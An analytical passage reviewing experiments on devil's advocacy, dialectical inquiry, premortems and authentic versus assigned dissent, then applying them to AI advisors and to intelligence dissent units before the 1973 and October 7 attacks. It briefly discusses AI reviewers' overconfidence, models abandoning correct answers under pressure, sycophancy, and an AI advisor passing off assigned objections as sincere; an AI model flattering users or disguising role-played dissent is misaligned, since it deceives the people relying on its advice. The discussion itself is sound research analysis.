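Valacich and Schwenk's experiment is the closest of the older studies to dissent through a screen. Groups worked on a case either face to face or through linked computers, with devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or uncriticised expert advice. The devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than the groups in the other two conditions. Groups on computers also came up with more alternatives than face-to-face groups, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. They liked the process better but were no more or less satisfied with the decision.

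Dialectical inquiry did better than devil's advocacy on assumptions in 1986, tied with it in 1989 and did worse in 1995. Devil's advocacy is also easier to run, since nobody has to build a second plan. An AI system removes most of that advantage because it can write a full counter-plan in about the time it takes to list objections, but the reader still has to read the counter-plan.

Results also depend on who takes part. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) sorted participants by cognitive complexity, roughly how many separate aspects of a problem a person notices and how well they connect them. They formed 25 groups whose members were either all high or all low in complexity, and assigned each group to use devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry on a complicated planning task.

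Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions overall, the reverse of the 1986 result, and took longer to write their plans. But devil's advocacy groups with low-complexity members produced worse recommendations than all the other groups and shared the discussion less equally. A plausible reason is that, as Mason complained in 1969, devil's advocacy damages a plan without offering a replacement, and people who see fewer sides to a problem find it harder to repair the plan.

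That finding suggests that giving novices bare objections may be risky, but the evidence is not very strong. The 25 groups were split across four combinations, with about six in each, so one or two unusual groups could account for much of the result. Stone and colleagues also had no condition without dissent, so even the weakest groups may have done better with a critic than they would have without one.

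In an ordinary business case everyone reads the same pages, but real committees are usually more like hidden-profile tasks, in which members hold different information. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave teams such a task. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but they also had more affective conflict (personal friction rather than disagreement about the task).

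Waddell and colleagues thought the friction might make a team worse at carrying out its solution, and recommended the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking. They also expected the benefit to shrink when the clues point more strongly towards the wrong option, because it had done so in similar experiments.

Dissent probably helps by giving people a reason to share what they know. The official who knows the hospital rosters may say nothing while everybody agrees on closing the schools, but may bring up nurses' childcare once somebody attacks the plan. An AI advisor's objections could have the same effect if officials read them together. If one person consults the AI alone, with a briefing that leaves out the rosters, it can ask how many nurses need childcare but can't supply the number.

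### Premortems and the missing evidence on quality

In a premortem, the people who made the plan raise the objections to it. An AI system could run the exercise without raising any itself, which would avoid some of the problems with fluent but weak criticism. Premortems are popular with managers and psychologists, but in *The premortem*, a chapter of an online guide to corporate decisions, Collins describes the research on them as thin.

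Gary Klein's 2007 article on the premortem relies on one experiment. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked some people to imagine that an event had certainly happened and others to consider that it might happen. The first group listed about 30% more reasons for the event. Klein reported this as a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but as Collins points out, Mitchell and colleagues never assessed whether the reasons were any good. If a ministry's list of ways the closure could fail grows from ten items to thirteen, the extra three might include a new risk, such as one involving the nurses, or they might just reword earlier ones.

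Klein also describes a team that was building software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then warned that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem worked much as a devil's advocate does in a hidden profile, by giving people a reason to say what they already knew. Because this is an anecdote from the technique's main promoter, it shows how a premortem can help but is weak evidence of how often it does.

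The first controlled test of the premortem used a plan much like the one in the school case. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza under five conditions. By Collins's account, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. Confidence rose again after the students proposed solutions, most of all in the premortem group.

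We can't tell from the experiment whether the students were right to regain confidence, because no country used their revised plans in an outbreak. Their solutions may have fixed real problems, or the exercise may only have made them feel they had tested a plan that was no better than before.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, added a useful control by having some people imagine that the plan had succeeded. The plan was a minor one, a university's instruction that everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, which suggests that the effect depends on imagining failure rather than just picturing the future. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did the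 premortem alone and those who did it in groups. This is mildly encouraging for a single person working with an assistant, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### Less confidence and better plans

Lowering someone's confidence helps only if they were overconfident, and even then it may not change their decision. Suppose an official thinks the closure plan has a 90% chance of working and a rival plan has an 80% chance. If a premortem lowers both estimates by 20 points, they may be closer to the truth, but closure still ranks higher. To improve the choice, the exercise has to lower confidence in bad plans more than in good ones.

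The largest set of premortem experiments suggests that this gap matters. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or tried to solve anagrams. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. The others, depending on the study, imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction.

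The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it didn't make people more likely to act, possibly because they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. However, these were individuals thinking about their own performance, and luck does have a large effect on the result of a basketball playoff. When a team reviews a plan together and the plan's author hears colleagues list its faults, the team has less opportunity to blame outside factors.

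A smaller study casts doubt even on the effect on confidence. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2004 that students became less overconfident about an exam, and more realistic about how long their preparation would take, after listing reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried and failed to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). Listing reasons for a possible failure is a weaker exercise than imagining that failure has already happened, so the failed replication counts more against general advice to consider the opposite than against premortems.

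Two studies of plans and results were more favourable. In the first, Gallop and colleagues (2016) trained 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then spent 45 minutes on the same scenario, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, listing the risks and recommending changes. A panel of senior faculty members scored the lists without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as good quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

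Collins reports that the premortem teams identified significantly more good-quality risks and made better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the researchers could also check the teams' lists for serious risks that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of these. This is much better evidence than a fall in confidence, but it comes from only about 20 teams. Also, a list of sixteen risks helps only if somebody picks out the fatal one.

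The other favourable study, *Premortem light* (2016), tested a short premortem with 48 army officer cadets at Michigan Technological University, who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used the premortem before half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan before the rest, so the researchers could compare each team with itself. With the premortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer to complete the whole course.

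The cadets carried out their own plans within minutes of making them, which almost no other experiment in this literature required. Their experiment is also the best evidence that a premortem can improve results as well as plans. But the cadets could easily fix a faulty plan by trying something else at the obstacle. A health ministry can't test a four-week closure and change it the same afternoon, so it would depend more on having identified the right fault in the premortem.

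AI systems may not respond to such exercises as people do, but they show a similar gap between confidence and judgement. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes tests where AI agents reviewed completed software work and estimated the chance that it had succeeded. Reviewers with ordinary instructions tended to note the good features and rarely tried to prove the work wrong. One gave a small fix in a library catalogue program an 85% chance of success because the added line looked plausible. The experimenters then told reviewers to look for bugs and ways the work could fail before giving an estimate.

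| Measure | Model | Ordinary review | Search for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| | Claude | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Telling success from failure (0.5 is chance) | GPT | About 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | Gemini | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| | Claude | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated chance of success and the actual success rate. The second measure is the chance that a reviewer gives a higher estimate to a piece of work that succeeded than to one that failed. GPT became considerably better calibrated but no better at telling good work from bad. A reviewer can produce this pattern by becoming more pessimistic about everything. Claude improved on both measures. The search also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

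A developer who wants an AI advisor to object only to doubtful plans needs a higher score on the second measure. A score of 0.64 is still far below the minimum of 0.80 that the selective advisor imagined earlier would get.

### Ratings, real outcomes and unfamiliar problems

Judges in the group experiments rated written recommendations, usually because the case had no single right answer. A thorough document with clear assumptions and several alternatives looks good to a judge, and structured dissent is designed to produce that kind of document. Such a document probably leads to good decisions more often than a careless one, but nobody can tell how much more often from the ratings alone.

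The psychologist Janet Sniezek ran one of the few comparisons that checked groups' forecasts against actual outcomes. Collins recounts it secondhand in *Improving deliberation*. Groups of five undergraduates received 14 months of sales figures for a campus shop and forecast the next month's sales. Each member first made an estimate alone, and the group then chose a figure by one of four methods. In the dialectic condition, members saw the average of their estimates and thought of every reason why sales might be higher or lower. In the Delphi condition, they revised their estimates anonymously over several rounds. In the dictator condition, they discussed who was the best forecaster and used that person's figure.

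| Forecast | Reduction in error, compared with averaging the members' estimates |
|---|---|
| Best member's own estimate | 11.6% |
| Dictator | 7.5% |
| Delphi | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | 1.3% |
| Consensus | 0.8% |

Dialectic's half-point advantage over consensus is too small to mean anything in an experiment of this size. The best member beat every method, whereas Schweiger and Sandberg found that conflict groups outperformed their best members. The difference may come from the scoring. If five people each contribute one good point to a report, it can be better than any of them could have written alone. But a forecast is a single number, and combining a good estimate with four worse ones usually makes it worse.

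Discussion had this effect on the dictators. After talking to the others, they moved their estimates towards the group average, and their final figures had on average 8.5% more error than their first ones. The groups were fairly good at choosing their best forecaster, but then talked that person out of a better answer. The sales test clearly shows discussion harming people who had started out more accurate than their colleagues, though it wasn't dialectical inquiry in Mason's sense because nobody built a counter-plan.

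Business simulations are a compromise between rated reports and real events. Teams run imaginary companies over several simulated years, and a computer calculates the financial results. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, argued that a simulation resembles real strategy more closely than a written case does, because teams have to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions and may have to choose between quick profits and a strong later position. Simko ran the same game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and measured return on investment, unit costs, and spending on plant and research.

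Dialectical inquiry and a variant that Simko called dialectical exchange both outperformed consensus. The two did about equally well, but participants perceived significantly less conflict with dialectical exchange, so the friction in these procedures may come partly from their design rather than from disagreement itself. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reported two experiments with the same game and included devil's advocacy as well. Dialectical inquiry left teams in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and members were more satisfied with it, contrary to the earlier studies. The participants were business students and experienced managers, much like Simko's, so the two works may not be fully independent. The game's programmers also decided which strategies would succeed, so a team can do well by working out the program.

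Managers and students gave broadly similar results, so the use of students may matter less than critics feared. A bigger problem is that nearly everyone in these experiments, including the managers, worked on a company or plan they had never seen before, so they had no record of being right about it. Specialists in a familiar field make more good decisions that dissent could overturn, and none of these experiments tested dissent on such specialists.

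Most of the experiments also ended when the group handed in its answer, so they couldn't show whether teams less accepting of their plans carried them out badly, or what happens after months of objections. With practice, the managers in the 1989 study got better at arguing, but they were arguing with colleagues over a few tasks. An official who reads an assistant's objections to every proposal for a year might improve in the same way, or might stop reading them.

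Average scores also don't show how many wrong decisions dissent corrects and how many right ones it spoils, which affects how far any of these results carry over to better decision makers. Suppose an experiment could mark decisions right or wrong, and dissent raised the share of right ones from 50% to 60%. Dissent might have corrected 20% of the wrong decisions and spoiled none of the right ones, or corrected 60% and spoiled 40%. At the same rates, a ministry that is right 80% of the time would rise to 84% accuracy with the first procedure and fall to 60% with the second.

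## Experiments comparing assigned objectors with sincere ones

Most experiments on devil's advocacy compare an assigned critic with no critic at all, so they can't show whether a sincere critic would do better. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, ran two experiments that kept the objections the same and changed only the objector's apparent sincerity. Researchers on group decisions still cite the results against devil's advocacy. The results also raise a doubt about AI advisors, because a system that objects on instruction looks a lot like Nemeth's assigned critics.

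### One script with several labels

Nemeth began the first experiment in 1998 with three graduate students and describes it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from $1–$75,000 to more than $525,000. Nemeth had tested the case beforehand and knew that people would prefer a low award. Every participant did start below $150,000.

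The arguments that appeared on each screen actually came from a program. After the first ballot, participants learned that two of the others agreed with them. The remaining member, person B, behaved differently in each condition:

- With no dissent, B also wanted a low award.
- With sincere dissent, B argued for a high award, apparently out of conviction.
- With a devil's advocate, B made exactly the same arguments for a high award, but because the experimenter had asked for them.

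Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and noted whether each person had considered both sides or mainly defended a low award.

People who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, and balanced the two sides. People who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held, and Nemeth thought they were convincing themselves that they had been right. In the school case, a minister who already favors closing the schools might hear "let me play devil's advocate" and think of more reasons to close them. But the comparison is with sincere dissent, so it doesn't show that people would think better with no objector at all.

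Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, and may have assumed that B secretly agreed with them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this possibility in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from a fixed script. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

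| What the group knew of the objector's own view | Had the experimenter asked for the objections? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the objections | No | More of them, and more creative |
| Believed the objections | Yes | No significant gain |
| Disagreed with the objections | Yes | No significant gain |
| Unknown | Yes | No significant gain |

The second row is surprising because the group knew that the objector believed the objections, yet the benefit still disappeared once the experimenter had asked for them. The bottom two rows are easier to explain, since a group has good reason to discount objections from someone who would have objected to any plan. Nemeth's explanation for the second row is that people treat a role-player as an actor even when the role-player is sincere. The result could also be partly due to chance, since a single laboratory experiment can't easily establish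 that three versions of a procedure are equally ineffective.

The "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from the script, so Nemeth and colleagues tested the effect of what the group believed about the objector, not of sincerity itself. This suggests that how an AI advisor introduces its objections may matter as much as what, if anything, it believes.

Neither experiment scored a decision as right or wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, note that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better. They also doubt that reading an opposing view by yourself has the same effect as arguing about it in a group.

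### Devil's advocates in groups that already disagree

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) let participants argue with each other. They recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, asked each of them which option they preferred, and then formed 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in the others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and the rest didn't.

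The researchers studied how groups sought further information. A group that favours one option tends to look for material that supports it, as when a ministry leaning towards closure asks for studies of closures that worked. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy. Lower confidence seemed to be an important reason, since disagreement made groups less sure of themselves and less confident groups searched more evenly.

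This comparison is more realistic than Nemeth's but less controlled. A member who really prefers another option has reasons for it and may keep returning to them, while a devil's advocate has to invent a case and may do so half-heartedly. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of sincerity itself.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used almost the same design to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it. Participants divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Only groups that disagreed from the start and also had a devil's advocate escalated less. A devil's advocate did not reduce escalation in like-minded groups.

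This may be because a devil's advocate gives the real dissenter an ally, or at least makes it harder for the other two to outvote that person and move on. If so, an AI objection might achieve little in a ministry where everyone favours closure, but a good deal in one where a single epidemiologist has unspoken doubts. Escalating less isn't always better, because some losing courses of action recover. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups that cut back were being rational.

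Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built a system for junior members who are reluctant to object openly. A junior member could send it a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own among objections it had generated itself. Presenting a sincere objection as a machine's is roughly the reverse of Nemeth's experiments, which presented scripted dissent as sincere. Junior members participated more with the system but felt less safe.

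### Dissenters who are wrong

Nemeth has long argued that dissent helps even when the dissenter is mistaken. *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) adds that dissent helps even when nobody values the dissenter. The best test of the first claim is the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which the task had a correct answer.

Students in groups of three acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was clearly the best, but the researchers divided the facts among the three members so that C looked mediocre to each.

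| Candidate | All the facts | What one member saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

In earlier trials, 87% of people who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share. In the experiment, members studied their own facts, handed back the sheets and wrote down a preference. The researchers used these preferences to form groups with different kinds of disagreement. The analysis covered 135 groups, including comparison groups in which every member had all the facts.

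| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Everyone in the groups in the first two rows began with a wrong answer, so those rows show how often discussion led a group to the right one. Groups whose members agreed at the start got there 7% of the time, compared with 26% for groups whose members disagreed. It made no difference whether one member opposed the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

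Dissenters who were wrong helped by making groups discuss more of the facts. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 in like-minded groups, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. The members of one like-minded group named their favourite, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any facts. Groups that disagreed were also less inclined to repeat facts that everyone already knew or that favoured the speaker's own choice.

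The amount of discussion statistically explained most of the improvement. But longer discussion is probably not enough, since groups in several earlier experiments discussed more without deciding better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the discussion also has to be less one-sided.

The difference between 7% and 26% only just reaches statistical significance (p = .044), and earlier results were mixed. In the original hidden-profile study of 1985, groups designed to disagree found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. This is weak evidence against dissent, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the preferences the researchers intended. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision‐making groups*, found that groups decided better when all three members disagreed than when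 one member opposed two. But there were only three candidates, so whenever all three members disagreed, one of them already preferred the best candidate. The 2006 study added a fourth candidate to avoid this problem.

The pilot experiment also can't show how often mistaken objections do harm, because no group began with everybody right and then heard a mistaken objection. Groups learned from the instructions that one candidate was clearly best and that each member held facts no one else had. A real committee has no such assurance, and might treat a mistaken dissenter as a nuisance instead of a reason to share information.

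The pilot experiment doesn't show that dissent has to be sincere, because no one in it played devil's advocate. An assigned objection might also get people to share what they know, as it seemed to in Waddell and colleagues' experiment, and the pilot results suggest it could do so even if it were mistaken. Getting people to share what they know is probably the most promising role for an AI objector in a group.

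### Which explanations apply to AI

Psychologists have several explanations for why assigned dissent is weak, and some apply to AI much better than others. Bad acting probably applies least. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) proposes AI agents as an alternative to human objectors, citing research showing that people assigned to the role can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and so produce superficial objections. Language models can argue fluently for almost any position, so an AI could well outperform a reluctant colleague. But better arguing wouldn't remove the disadvantage Nemeth found, because her assigned and sincere objectors used the same script and performed it equally well.

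The script also rules out differences in information as an explanation for Nemeth's results. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says dissent is powerful because someone believes something different, and doubts that the information has much to do with it. That may be true of the experiments, but it goes too far as a general claim. A real dissenter in a ministry often disagrees because of something the others haven't seen, an advantage that an AI working from the minister's own briefing lacks.

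Consistency is a third explanation. The psychologist Serge Moscovici studied it by having accomplices call blue slides green, and argued that a minority must defend a clear position consistently to change the majority's view. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a 1974 follow-up by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki. The accomplices influenced about a fifth of trials when their answers varied with the brightness of the slides, but had no influence when they said "green" in no obvious pattern.

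Current AI systems are often poor at holding a position, as when models abandoned correct climate answers. Developers can instruct an advisor to stand firm, but the 1974 result suggests that stubbornness isn't enough to persuade people. They seem to take a minority more seriously when its answers vary sensibly with what it is judging. An advisor that objects strongly to some plans and mildly to others may therefore be more persuasive than one that objects equally to all of them.

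The objector's courage could explain Nemeth's results, because the groups knew whether the objector had chosen to speak up. A junior official who tells the minister that closure is a mistake risks something, so colleagues infer that the official is fairly sure. They can't infer the same from an AI advisor's objection, because the AI takes no such risk. But it can object to a minister as easily as to a junior official, so a group might hear more objections.

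Risk may not be what makes dissent effective. Nemeth's objectors typed from behind partitions, where disagreeing was probably not very risky. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that a socially accepting climate can increase the cognitive benefits of dissent. If dissent worked mainly because it was risky, making it safer should weaken it. The study doesn't settle the matter, because people in an accepting group may also listen better.

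Nemeth's other explanation seems to apply to AI almost unchanged. She told Schlitz that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". No reply will change the mind of an official who is only playing a part, so the minister has little reason to think of a good reply. An AI instructed to oppose the plan presents the same problem. It may keep objecting whatever the minister says, or it may give in because its training rewarded agreement. Either way, the minister doesn't learn whether the reply was any good. The advisor could partly fix this by saying what would answer each objection. For example, it could promise to drop its point about nurses if the rosters show that fewer than one in twenty has a child at school, and the minister could then settle that point by checking.

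### Honest labels and genuine estimates

If assigned dissent is weaker because it is labelled as assigned, the easy fix is to hide the label. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard makes a rousing case against devil's advocacy, then admits that she was playing devil's advocate. Her case can persuade readers partly because they don't yet know she is playing a role. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, a pilot study from 2026, uses a similar method with mock juries. If the other five jurors all favour the same verdict, a trained accomplice votes the other way and offers a different reading of the evidence, which looks to them like sincere dissent.

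An AI advisor could easily present an assigned objection as sincere, but it would be deceiving its user. Labeling the objection as assigned avoids the deception but may also make the objection less effective. Repeating Nemeth's experiment with the same AI-written objections under different labels would show how much the label weakens them. The effect might be smaller than with people, because users may never have assumed that an assistant's objections came from conviction.

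A more promising approach is to have the advisor report its actual assessment. Suppose a ministry asks neutrally how likely the closure is to reduce deaths, and the system estimates 35%. If it then argues against closure and gives that figure, it isn't just arguing an assigned position, whether or not a language model can believe things as people do. Sycophancy could still distort the estimate, but this is probably as close as an AI can come to sincere dissent, which is another reason to tie triggers to the system's own doubts.

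Citing Nemeth's work, Product on Purpose draws a stricter conclusion in *Authentic Dissent*, a set of instructions for AI assistants. The instructions tell an assistant never to present its own contrary view as authentic dissent, and to recommend finding a real dissenter for high-stakes decisions. That recommendation is sensible, since a real dissenter may know things the assistant doesn't. But Nemeth's experiments compared people with people, so they can't show that an AI's honest estimate would fail in the way a human role-player does.

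Nemeth also makes an exception that complicates the case against assigned dissent. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to buy a stock, they must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get. Yet the firm assigns the memo, and the people writing it have just decided to buy the stock. If the exercise works, it is probably because the people making the decision spend days thinking seriously about how they could be wrong. An AI could write such a memo in a minute, but then the minister wouldn't do the thinking that Nemeth considers valuable. The AI might do more good by asking the minister to write the case against closure and then asking questions about it.

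## The record of official dissenters in intelligence and government

Governments tend to appoint official dissenters after an attack that their intelligence agencies failed to foresee. Unlike almost everyone in the laboratory experiments, these dissenters worked on real decisions in a field they knew, and had superiors who could ignore them.

### The American attempt of 1973 to 1975

On October 4, 1973, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that a major Arab-Israeli war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two days later. William Colby, who had been director of central intelligence for a month, agreed with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies' mistake came more from misreading the information they had than from lacking information. Colby wrote to Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus",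 and told his staff to design one.

In one of the staff's first trials, in January 1974, General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had someone play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought the role might be most useful for estimates that passed unanimously year after year, and he suggested printing the objections in an annex that labelled them as artificial.

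The staff then interviewed current and former managers of analysis and reported their views in a proposal in November 1974. Most of them disliked the idea of a permanent devil's advocate. Some argued that the role pushes its holder to increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. Nemeth found something close to this 25 years later. Others said that many papers had deadlines too tight for another round of argument. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for major estimates, expected such views to confuse policymakers. He also thought it would be rash to build a system on the assumption that majorities are wrong, since they are only sometimes wrong.

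These objections are reasonable, but they came from the people whose work the devil's advocate would have criticised. The proposal listed options from an ad hoc challenger to a new office as large as Carver's, and noted that managers were most willing to accept the ones least likely to have any real effect.

Richard Shryock, whose division wrote the proposal, thought the ideal challenger would not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence. He wanted the objections to go to the analysts and not to policymakers. This would avoid confusing policymakers, but it would also let analysts drop an objection before anyone else saw it. Keeping an AI advisor's objections internal by default has the same weakness.

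In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise in which certain conditions would trigger dissent. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate for a paper if it was unusually important to American interests, contained clearly controversial judgements, or would probably do serious harm if it was wrong. The officer would follow the paper from start to finish and collect other people's dissents. Controversy is an odd condition for a project that began with the 1973 war, because the agencies had broadly agreed that war was unlikely. The other two conditions would have covered that case.

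No reply from Colby is known, and the agencies never set up the mechanism. Everyone involved accepted that analysts reinforced each other's assumptions, but the managers preferred to address this through existing procedures.

### Team B and the Red Cell

The next American experiment used people who sincerely disagreed. In 1976 an outside board that advised the president believed the official estimates understated Soviet strength. It persuaded the new CIA director, George H. W. Bush, to let outsiders compete with the government's analysts. An "A team" of analysts faced a "B team" of outsiders in each of three contests. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked together constructively and without publicity.

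The third B team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was supposed to assess Soviet strategic objectives but produced a long attack on the analysts. Someone promptly leaked it to opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. Some of the team's forecasts were also badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235.

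Sincerity was not enough to make this team useful. Its members held hard-line views, so their errors tended to be in one direction, and publicity helped their political cause. A presidential commission later recommended that contrarian groups challenge assessments from more than the hard-line side.

Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the CIA to create the Red Cell, a small unit outside the main analytic offices. It writes papers meant to provoke thought, without claiming to be authoritative. This design avoids two of the 1974 objections because the unit picks its topics instead of delaying every paper, and readers know that its papers are speculative.

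The Red Cell's survival is weak evidence that it improves decisions. It had existed for a year when the October 2002 national estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented from the nuclear judgement in the same document, but the United States invaded Iraq five months later.

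### Israel's devil's advocate unit in 2023

Israel also responded to the 1973 war by creating an official dissenter but, unlike the United States, made the role permanent. Its military intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "on the contrary", to challenge prevailing assessments. By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024).

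The prevailing assessment that year was that Israel had deterred Hamas, which preferred governing Gaza to fighting. On October 7 fighters led by Hamas killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the unit had challenged the assessment four times in the preceding three weeks:

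- on September 21, in a written note
- on September 26, in a second note
- on September 26, in a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session
- on September 27, at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence

The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. By his account, both notes went to all military and government decision makers.

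This account comes from a television report about a letter the officer wrote in December, two months after the attack, when he had an obvious reason to remember his warnings as clear. But he gave dates and said the notes had circulated widely, so many people could have contradicted him if he had invented them.

His warning of a "confrontation" could have meant another exchange of rockets. The Jerusalem Post reports that only one person warned of an invasion, a non-commissioned officer known as V. who served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Military intelligence had obtained a Hamas invasion plan in 2022, and V. noticed Hamas forces rehearsing for something similar. A lieutenant colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed the scenario as imaginary. He either didn't pass V.'s warning to the head of military intelligence or did so only vaguely, four days before the attack.

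The official dissenter could therefore reach the leadership, but his published argument was about diplomacy. V. had detailed evidence but little access to the leadership. The military also had a "different opinion" procedure meant to pass dissenting assessments upwards whatever their author's rank, but it evidently didn't bring V.'s evidence to the people who heard the devil's advocate.

Later inquiries confirm much of the wider story. The military published part of its own investigation in February 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigators harshly criticised groupthink and recommended strengthening the devil's advocate unit, but they didn't consider this a major solution. They put more weight on hiring people with broader academic training and keeping specialists on one subject for longer. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review of estimates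 among the findings.

A second panel, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, examined 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. JNS quotes its conclusion that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had interpreted it properly. It is therefore fairly certain that the military had evidence against its main assumption and kept the assumption anyway.

It is much less clear who read the devil's advocate's notes or why they set them aside. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the military did not release its full investigation. The Turgeman panel published only a small part of its findings and gave its conclusions about responsibility orally, according to ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity*. A state commission might learn more. Israel's parliament gave initial approval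 to a bill to create one on November 25, 2026, by 65 votes to 50, but the bill must pass three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

### Producing an objection and acting on it

Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff for the unit would have made a difference, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. But they argue that training analysts in structured techniques, including devil's advocacy, would have helped them resist the conventional wisdom. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the first. A unit that specialised in devil's advocacy had already made the contrary argument, and several junior analysts had reached the same view without such techniques.

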